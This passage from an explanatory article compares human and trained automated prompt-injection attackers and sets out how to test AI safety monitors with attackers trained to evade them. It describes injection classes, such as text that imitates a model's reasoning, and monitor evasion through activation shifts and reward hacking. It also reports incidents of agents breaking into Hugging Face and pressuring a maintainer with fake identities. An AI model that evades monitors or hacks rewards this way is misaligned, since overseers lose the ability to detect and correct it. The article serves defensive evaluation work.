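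Difficulty also complicates the comparison. Few people automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automated attempts are more often on hard challenges. Mulla and colleagues think this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest challenges, but it should also lower automation's overall success rate. It may explain why mixed work did worse than pure automation, since users who fail by hand and then turn to a script are counted in the mixed group. Comparing results within a single challenge would remove the effect of difficulty, but the numbers are often tiny. On the challenge with the lowest success rate per attempt, automation solved 6%, or about one person, and manual work solved 4%.

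*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares human attackers with an OpenAI model that learned to attack a varied group of defender models while the defenders learned to resist it. The comparison used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran with 464 participants (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). When the target was GPT-5.1, the trained attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

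The 13% seems to describe a typical human attack, since the paper refers to *average* attack success. It can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. In the original competition, Claude Opus 4.5 held out in the most scenarios, and people still broke it in 13 of 37, or 35%, so GPT-5.1's share can't have been lower than that. If 13% is an average, the two best-known comparisons in this field measure human attackers differently. Nasr and colleagues counted the crowd's best attempt on each scenario, while OpenAI used something closer to the crowd's average.

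The human competitors had other disadvantages. GPT-5.1 joined partway through and received fewer attack attempts than the other models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In nearly every scenario, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. It's unclear from OpenAI's description whether its internal copy kept that requirement.

Even so, GPT-Red is a strong attacker, and comparisons with GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it from, help to show why. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. Practice against the target therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's advantage, and its extra training accounts for the rest. In another test, both models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios.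 They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-Red got further on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it never considers.

### Cost

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group needed fewer queries than the automated search to reach a given success rate, and the best participant used as few as 50. But a program can send hundreds of queries in the time a person takes to think of one. When the search succeeded, it usually succeeded early, after a median of between 13 and 110 queries depending on the defence and the target. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so many of the 800 allowed queries didn't help.

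Successful manual attacks on Crucible also took less time than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. (Mulla and colleagues say manual work was 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of these medians is nearly eight.) This difference mostly reflects which challenges people chose to automate. The advantage of automation is persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions, and one script succeeded only after 613 failed attempts, which hardly anyone would have made by hand.

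The main choice for automated systems is whether to use queries on preparation or on each test. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on a standard set of harmful requests. Against Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, the paper's own system, also called AutoRedTeamer, succeeded 82% of the time with 14 queries per request, after 82 queries of preparation. A rival needed eight queries per request, after 60,000 of preparation, and succeeded 67% of the time. A tree search with no preparation took 762 queries per request and succeeded 60% of the time. Templates written by a person needed no search and succeeded 63% of the time. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same templates succeeded 14% of the time and AutoRedTeamer 28%.

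GPT-Red is at the far end of this scale. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. The human competition took three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes, not counting the organisers' work. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) points out that search methods don't require training an attacker, but they have to refine their attacks afresh for every test. For a company that needs huge numbers of attacks against each new model, a trained attacker may well be the cheapest option. A university group that wants to check one defence would be better off running a search or spending an afternoon writing attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences manually.

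Training can also cost a lot without improving the attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier reinforcement-learning methods found no successful attacks against frontier models, so the attacker never received a reward to learn from. The paper proposes a curriculum that starts with weaker targets and moves on to stronger ones.

A simple automated attacker with a small budget may not help either. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written injections failed in all 20 tries against each model in one test, and that an automated attacker then found nothing they had missed. The paper calls this attacker a reinforcement-learning baseline, but it was closer to a random search that kept its best result. The finding applies only to that method and budget, as the paper states.

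### New kinds of attack

The evidence is weakest on novelty. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks their search had produced and noticed no completely new strategy, only ones already in the literature or on the internet. They describe this as a judgement "at a glance" and don't report a systematic check. AutoRedTeamer adds attacks to its library, but it gets many of them by implementing or recombining attacks from recent research papers, so an attack that is new to the system may be one that people published months earlier.

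OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the best-known claim that a trained attacker found attacks human red teams had missed. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. During each attempt, the attacker could test an idea in a simulator and see the agent's actions and all of its reasoning, including the parts OpenAI hides from the public. OpenAI says it observed novel strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports".

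That is a claim of novelty in the full sense, and OpenAI was well placed to make it because it had both sets of attacks. But readers can do little to check the claim, because the post doesn't say how many new strategies there were, how OpenAI decided that two strategies were different, or how large the human campaign was. In the post's demonstration, a planted email leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. This shows that the attacker could cause a harmful sequence of actions, but OpenAI does not present it as one of the strategies that people had missed.

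A later example can be checked, and it counts against the claim that people had missed the attack. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI credits an early version with finding a "novel class" of attack, which uses text that imitates the target model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the same class in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, and two of them had already entered it in a public contest that OpenAI sponsored (Durner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). MCML reported rankings from that contest in August 2025 (*Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*). In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran late that year, participants used the strategy nearly 14,000 times, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that the organisers identified.

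In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the work by Ye and colleagues and call their own attacker's discovery "independently novel". That may be right, though they don't give a date for the discovery. Rediscovering one of the best human strategies from rewards alone is impressive, but it isn't an example of something human red teams missed. Ye and colleagues also explained the weakness, which can't be done from a success rate alone. They traced it to models judging who wrote a passage more by its style than by its label.

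An apparently new attack can also just exploit a flaw in the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker raised its score through mere repetition, which gave no useful evidence about the defence. Attackers trained with OpenAI's method commonly exploited edge cases, in which the target technically broke a rule without doing anything the rule was meant to prevent. This is ordinary reward hacking by the attacker. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

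Reinforcement learning gives an attacker that has found one reliable trick little reason to look for another. Attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the best trained attacker succeeded 37.8% of the time on unfamiliar goals, compared with 20.9% for the baseline, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied. Adding a reward for variety sometimes helped and sometimes made training collapse.

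To measure novelty, researchers need a list of strategies to compare against. *AutoPI* (2026) proposes a fixed catalogue of injection techniques and measures how much of it an attacker covers. It notes that the red-teaming pipeline for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new techniques but has no published coverage figures. A fixed catalogue can only show which of its listed techniques an attacker has missed, so a person still has to recognise when a strategy outside it is new.

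Comparing trained attackers with human red teams also requires measuring the humans, because what they miss depends on how long they search. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks. Success also depended on a few individuals. One participant wrote a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A red team without that person might have missed the whole family, and a comparison with an automated attacker would then have had a different result. NIST, the US standards agency, still regards such competitions as a key way to test defences against the kind of people who will attack them.

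### Retraining the agent on what the attacker finds

A developer can benefit from a trained attacker even if it finds nothing new, because it produces attacks in the quantities that training requires. OpenAI used its Atlas attacker in a loop:

1. The attacker finds a class of injection that works on the current agent.
2. OpenAI trains an updated agent against the attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still succeed.
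3. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve other safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.
4. The attacker goes to work on the new agent.

After the attacker uncovered a new class of injections, OpenAI gave all Atlas users an agent produced by this process. It did this before publishing the post, and it did not publish success rates from before and after the change.

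Training the attacker alongside the defender helps because a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks tends to learn to resist only those attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested one model trained this way to resist prompt injections. AgentDojo's standard attacks reportedly succeeded against it 2% of the time, but their search succeeded 96% of the time. In OpenAI's experiments, defenders trained alongside an improving attacker ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

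OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's attacks that imitate the target's reasoning succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the copy of the human competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%, and the attacks people had written for the original competition all failed.

These are large improvements, but the tests were easier for GPT-5.6 than they look. The model had learned from GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's low success rate may partly reflect the model recognising its style. The human attacks dated from 2025, and the attackers had no chance to adapt them. OpenAI also held back whole types of task and the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks from training. On these, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, which is probably a better guide to how it would handle something unfamiliar.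 Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

### What an outside attacker can't show about a policy

A trained attacker and a policy trained under a monitor's penalty both come from a search for whatever scores well, but they control different things, so one may be a poor model of the other. The attacker writes text for the target to read and cannot change the target itself. Under OpenAI's rules, GPT-Red could alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. A policy writes the output that the monitor checks, and each update changes its weights. The coding model that Wong and colleagues trained against a probe eventually evaded it by shifting its own activations, which no outsider could have done with text alone.

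Their incentives also differ. An attacker is rewarded for causing a failure, and researchers usually give it a lot of help. Nasr and colleagues showed their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of each defence, and OpenAI often let GPT-Red see how likely the target had been to produce each word. The coding model had only its reward to learn from, so a dedicated attacker may find a weakness that such a policy would almost never find. An attacker may also fail to get past a monitor that a policy could evade, because the policy can change things the attacker can't.

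Most of the targets in these studies were agents that should have ignored an injected instruction, rather than monitors. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that come closest to monitors. The filters scan text for injections and block whatever they flag. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search got past three of them at least 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, which let it improve its attacks gradually. Two of the filters also raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

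Even this was a harder problem than the one a misbehaving policy has to solve. The search had two conflicting aims, because it had to find text that looked harmless to the filter but still persuaded the agent to misbehave. A policy that has already learned to hack only has to get past the monitor. To imitate that situation, an attacker would have to write the outputs that the monitor reads, on the same tasks and with the same feedback as the policy.

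## Using a trained attacker to test a monitor

An evaluator can build an attacker by copying the policy and training the copy to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The evaluator records how much of the copy's misbehaviour the monitor detects as training goes on.

Training an attacker is worthwhile because random testing seldom reveals rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine learning systems, consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker that learns from its attempts may find it quickly.

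The attacker's reward determines what the test measures. In most of the experiments described so far, the policy earned its reward for the task and lost some of it when a monitor flagged the output. Those experiments show whether ordinary training would lead to evasion, while rewarding the attacker for undetected misbehaviour shows whether a search could find a way past the monitor. A monitor might fail this harder test and still work in ordinary training, if the policy rarely produces the kind of output the monitor misses.

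### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues ask for a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness without one. For example, "this judge catches reward hacking" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the judge catches at least 80% of test tampering by a 4-billion-parameter model trained against the judge's verdicts for 400 steps.

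The evaluator also has to report what feedback the attacker gets. The attacker might see only the monitor's verdict, or also a numerical score, a judge's written reasons or a probe's internal workings. Nasr and colleagues point out that a bare pass or fail makes an attack close to random search, because it doesn't show which failures came closest. They had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Giving their search a description of the defence raised its success rate from 76% to 95% against MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies partly on a hidden prompt.

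Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption security researchers call Kerckhoffs's principle. A developer can reasonably keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Attackers probably can work out a judge's instructions that way. The coding model that Wong and colleagues trained never saw its judge's instructions, but it still learned to write hacks the judge overlooked.

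Changing one condition at a time helps show what improves the attacker's results. Anthropic's test gave Mythos Preview both extra attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, so either could explain why it did better than with a single attempt.

### What counts as an evasion

An attacker learns whatever its reward favours, so the evaluator needs an independent check on whether the attacker really misbehaved. In a coding task, the evaluator can run each program on the real tests. Other tasks may need a language model as the judge, and Nasr and colleagues warn that an attacker can learn to exploit that model too. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used a language-model judge for the reward but measured success with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. In early experiments, when a single garak detector supplied the reward, the attacker wrote simpler attacks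 and hacked the reward more often.

The attacker must also still do its task. Blank or meaningless answers may get past a monitor, but they are useless. Wong and colleagues called a run degenerate if its share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's, and counted such runs as hacked. When the aim is to test the monitor, counting degenerate and hacked runs separately is more informative, because a developer wouldn't need a monitor to notice that a model had stopped working.

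The evaluator should also set the monitor's threshold in advance and report its false positive rate, because nothing can evade a monitor that flags every output.

### Why one detection rate is not enough

Software engineers learned several of these lessons from fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seemed to compare single runs. In the researchers' own tests on one program, one run of the tool AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one run of a newer version, AFLFast, found around 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single runs had ranked the tools in the wrong order.

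Whether an attacker learns to evade a monitor also depends partly on chance. In one of the maths experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the policy learned to evade the monitor in one run out of three. If a third of all runs lead to evasion, an evaluator who tries three random seeds has a 30% chance of seeing no evasion. With ten seeds, the chance is under 2%.

Results also depend on where the search starts. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file but only 24 when it started from a small non-empty one. A trained attacker starts from the original model and any examples of hacking that model has seen, so the evaluator should report both.

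The result also depends on how long the attacker trains. Suppose two monitors have the same false positive rate and give these invented results:

| Attacker's training steps | Misbehaviour monitor A catches | Misbehaviour monitor B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 85% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% |
| 400 | 35% | 80% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 78% |

Monitor A is better for checking models that have never trained against it, but Monitor B is much better for use in the reward during a long training run. A single detection rate from any row would not show this difference.

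Such reversals happen. On one program, Klees and colleagues found AFL significantly ahead after 6 hours and AFLFast ahead after 24. *SoK* (2024), a later review of fuzzing research, repeats their advice to run each test for 24 hours and plot the results over time. Progress can also be sudden. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training it had a few partial successes and then improved rapidly, so with a smaller training budget the detector would have looked secure.

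The attacker's effort is probably best measured by the number of outputs the monitor has scored, because the evaluator can compare that number with a real training run. A coding run by Wong and colleagues involved about 100,000 answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated more than five million during its training. A test of a few hundred attempts therefore gives little idea of how a monitor would hold up as part of the reward.

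### No evasions in 300 runs

Suppose an evaluator trains 300 attackers independently and none of them learns to evade the monitor. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing an evasion, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The evaluator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such runs would produce an evasion. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the upper limit.

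The bound applies only to the same kind of attacker, with the same tasks, feedback and training budget. It also requires independent runs. If the evaluator trains ten attackers and collects 30 outputs from each, that counts as only ten runs, and the upper bound is 26%. Few people could afford to train 300 copies of a large model, so most clean results will be based on closer to ten runs.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a claim that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters in a monitor test too, because if the evaluator's independent check detects only half of all evasions, the bound for 300 clean runs doubles to about 2%.

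### When a failed search means a poor attacker

A statistical bound cannot correct for a weak attacker. Researchers who study *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to mislead a model, have often mistaken a failed attack for evidence of a strong defence. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), 13 defences were weaker than reported, even though they were published after the field had guidelines for testing them.

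One common cause is *gradient masking*, in which a defence disrupts the signal that an attack uses to improve but leaves the weakness in place. Something similar can happen with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If the monitor flags everything the attacker writes at the start, the attacker may never improve, even if a way past the monitor exists.

An evaluator can check for this by running the same attacker without the monitor, to confirm that it learns to misbehave at all. The evaluator can also plant a flaw in a copy of the monitor and see whether the attacker finds it, but finding it shows only basic competence. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, cites an argument from earlier work that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones.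 Carlini and colleagues advise checking that an attack succeeds more often as its budget grows.

It also helps to know whether the search was still finding anything new when it stopped. *STADS* (2018) treats a fuzzer's discoveries like species in an ecological survey and estimates the probability that the next input will reveal a new one. A simple estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 50 styles of output each appear exactly once among an attacker's last 1,000 outputs, about 5% of its next outputs should be in styles it hasn't shown before, so stopping there would be premature. A low percentage is less conclusive, because an attacker that keeps learning may start writing differently.

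Even a good attacker can't prove that a monitor is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is still a useful result if the attempt was serious and the evaluator reports its limits.

### Estimating how many strategies remain

When people and a trained attacker both find ways past a monitor, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many they have missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Software engineers use this *capture-recapture* method when two inspectors look for defects in the same code. If the inspectors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ defects and $m$ of these are on both lists, the simplest estimate of the total, which El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating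 Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose people find 20 strategies, the attacker finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 strategies. The people found 12 of the attacker's 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all strategies, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50, so about 12 remain undiscovered. A correction for small samples, which El Emam and Laitenberger recommend, gives a total of 49. Accounting for chance alone, the total could range from roughly 38 to 61.

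The calculation assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both searches will tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. The same lists could come from a monitor with 100 weaknesses:

| Strategies | Number that exist | Found by people | Found by the attacker | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 20 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
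| Hard to find | 80 | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

The people found 11 of the attacker's 16 easy strategies but only one of its 14 hard ones. Most of the 40% they found overall were therefore easy, while 13 of the 18 they missed were hard.

El Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect by simulating inspections of code with 30 defects. When both inspectors were highly skilled and all the defects were easy, the median corrected estimate was exactly right. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard, the median for the same inspectors was 53% too low. For two weak inspectors, it was 17% too low even when all the defects were easy. Briand and colleagues tested the method on real inspections by NASA software professionals and found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, while a human team and one trained attacker count as only two.

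The two lists also have to be independent. An attacker trained on human attacks will find many of the same strategies as people, which lowers the estimate further. If people and the attacker specialise in different kinds of strategy, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

El Emam and Laitenberger argue that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect again. They considered rules under which a team stops once it has found an estimated 57% or 70% of the defects. In the example, the team found 38 out of an estimated 50, or 76%. It would stop under either rule, even though it had found only 38% of the actual total. When both searches favour the same easy strategies, the estimate is a more reliable reason to keep looking than to stop.

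The estimate also depends on what counts as one strategy. Klees and colleagues found that 57,142 crashing inputs, all "unique" by a popular automatic method, came from bugs that nine patches fixed. Similarly, an evaluator could treat two evasions as one strategy if a single repair to the monitor stops both. The evaluator has to choose the definition before counting. If a stricter definition of "the same strategy" cut the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimate would double to 100.

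Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, note that red teaming has no standard definition of success and argue for automation that complements human judgement. People are still needed, for example, to decide which evasions belong together.

### Repairing the monitor

Some evasions will depend on quirks of the monitor under test. This limits what the evaluator can conclude about monitors in general, but those evasions still matter to a developer who relies on that monitor. The evaluator can identify these monitor-specific evasions by scoring the attacker's outputs with held-out monitors. In the coding experiment, much of the evasion seemed to work on other judges too.

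The developer can add the evasions to a probe's training data or rewrite a judge's instructions to cover them. People and software can share this work. Zhang and colleagues suggest having software generate variations on expert-written prompts, and it could also generate variations on a strategy that a person has identified.

The repaired monitor may have only memorised the evasions it was shown. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on known hacks had a similar weakness, since the model's activations drifted away from it only in runs with new seeds. A developer can test for overfitting by leaving whole families of strategies out of the repair and checking whether the repaired monitor catches them. A more demanding test is to train a new attacker against the repaired monitor.

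For the same reason, a developer who trains the monitor on attacks needs to keep producing new ones. Let $\theta$ stand for the monitor's adjustable parameters and $L(\theta, a)$ for its error on an attack $a$. The aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a \in A} \; L(\theta, a)$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks the threat model allows. With a fixed list of attacks, the monitor only has to do well on that list. But each change to $\theta$ can also change which attack in $A$ works best, and the new one may not be on the list. The developer therefore has to let the attacker search again after each update. Nasr and colleagues report that in work on image classifiers, adversarial training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. The monitor also needs fresh honest outputs in each round, or it may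 learn to flag everything.

Even a monitor that does well against the trained attacker has to stay out of the production model's reward. Otherwise production training becomes another search for ways past it, perhaps with far more attempts than the attacker had. If the monitor then stopped flagging anything, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the monitor.

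Choosing between models can have a similar effect without any reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all misbehave, and the test monitor misses the problem in one. If the developer releases the model with the cleanest result, it will be that one. A developer who uses one monitor to choose between models should keep another for the final check.

### Containing the attacker

The attacker can safely train against the test monitor only if nothing it learns reaches the production model. No production model should start from the attacker's weights or train on its outputs. Haskins and colleagues found that even descriptions of a monitor can speed up evasion.

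A model that can run code or use the internet may also do damage during the test. An evaluator who deliberately rewards undetected misbehaviour should plan for problems at least as serious as two incidents from 2026 that Wong and colleagues mention. In one, agents built on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. In the other, during a separate cybersecurity evaluation, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

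The attacker should work in an isolated environment with invented data and no real accounts or outside connections. It shouldn't have access to the scoring code, since changing its own score would be the easiest way to earn a high reward. The monitor under test can't also serve as the safeguard, because the attacker is learning to get past it. Limits on what the attacker can do have to hold even when every monitor misses its actions.

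Publishing the results carries a similar risk. Nasr and colleagues published their methods and examples of successful attacks, arguing that secrecy would give developers a false sense of security. If a monitor is already in use, the evaluator can publish the experimental design and detection curves but give the attacker's outputs only to the people who will fix the monitor.
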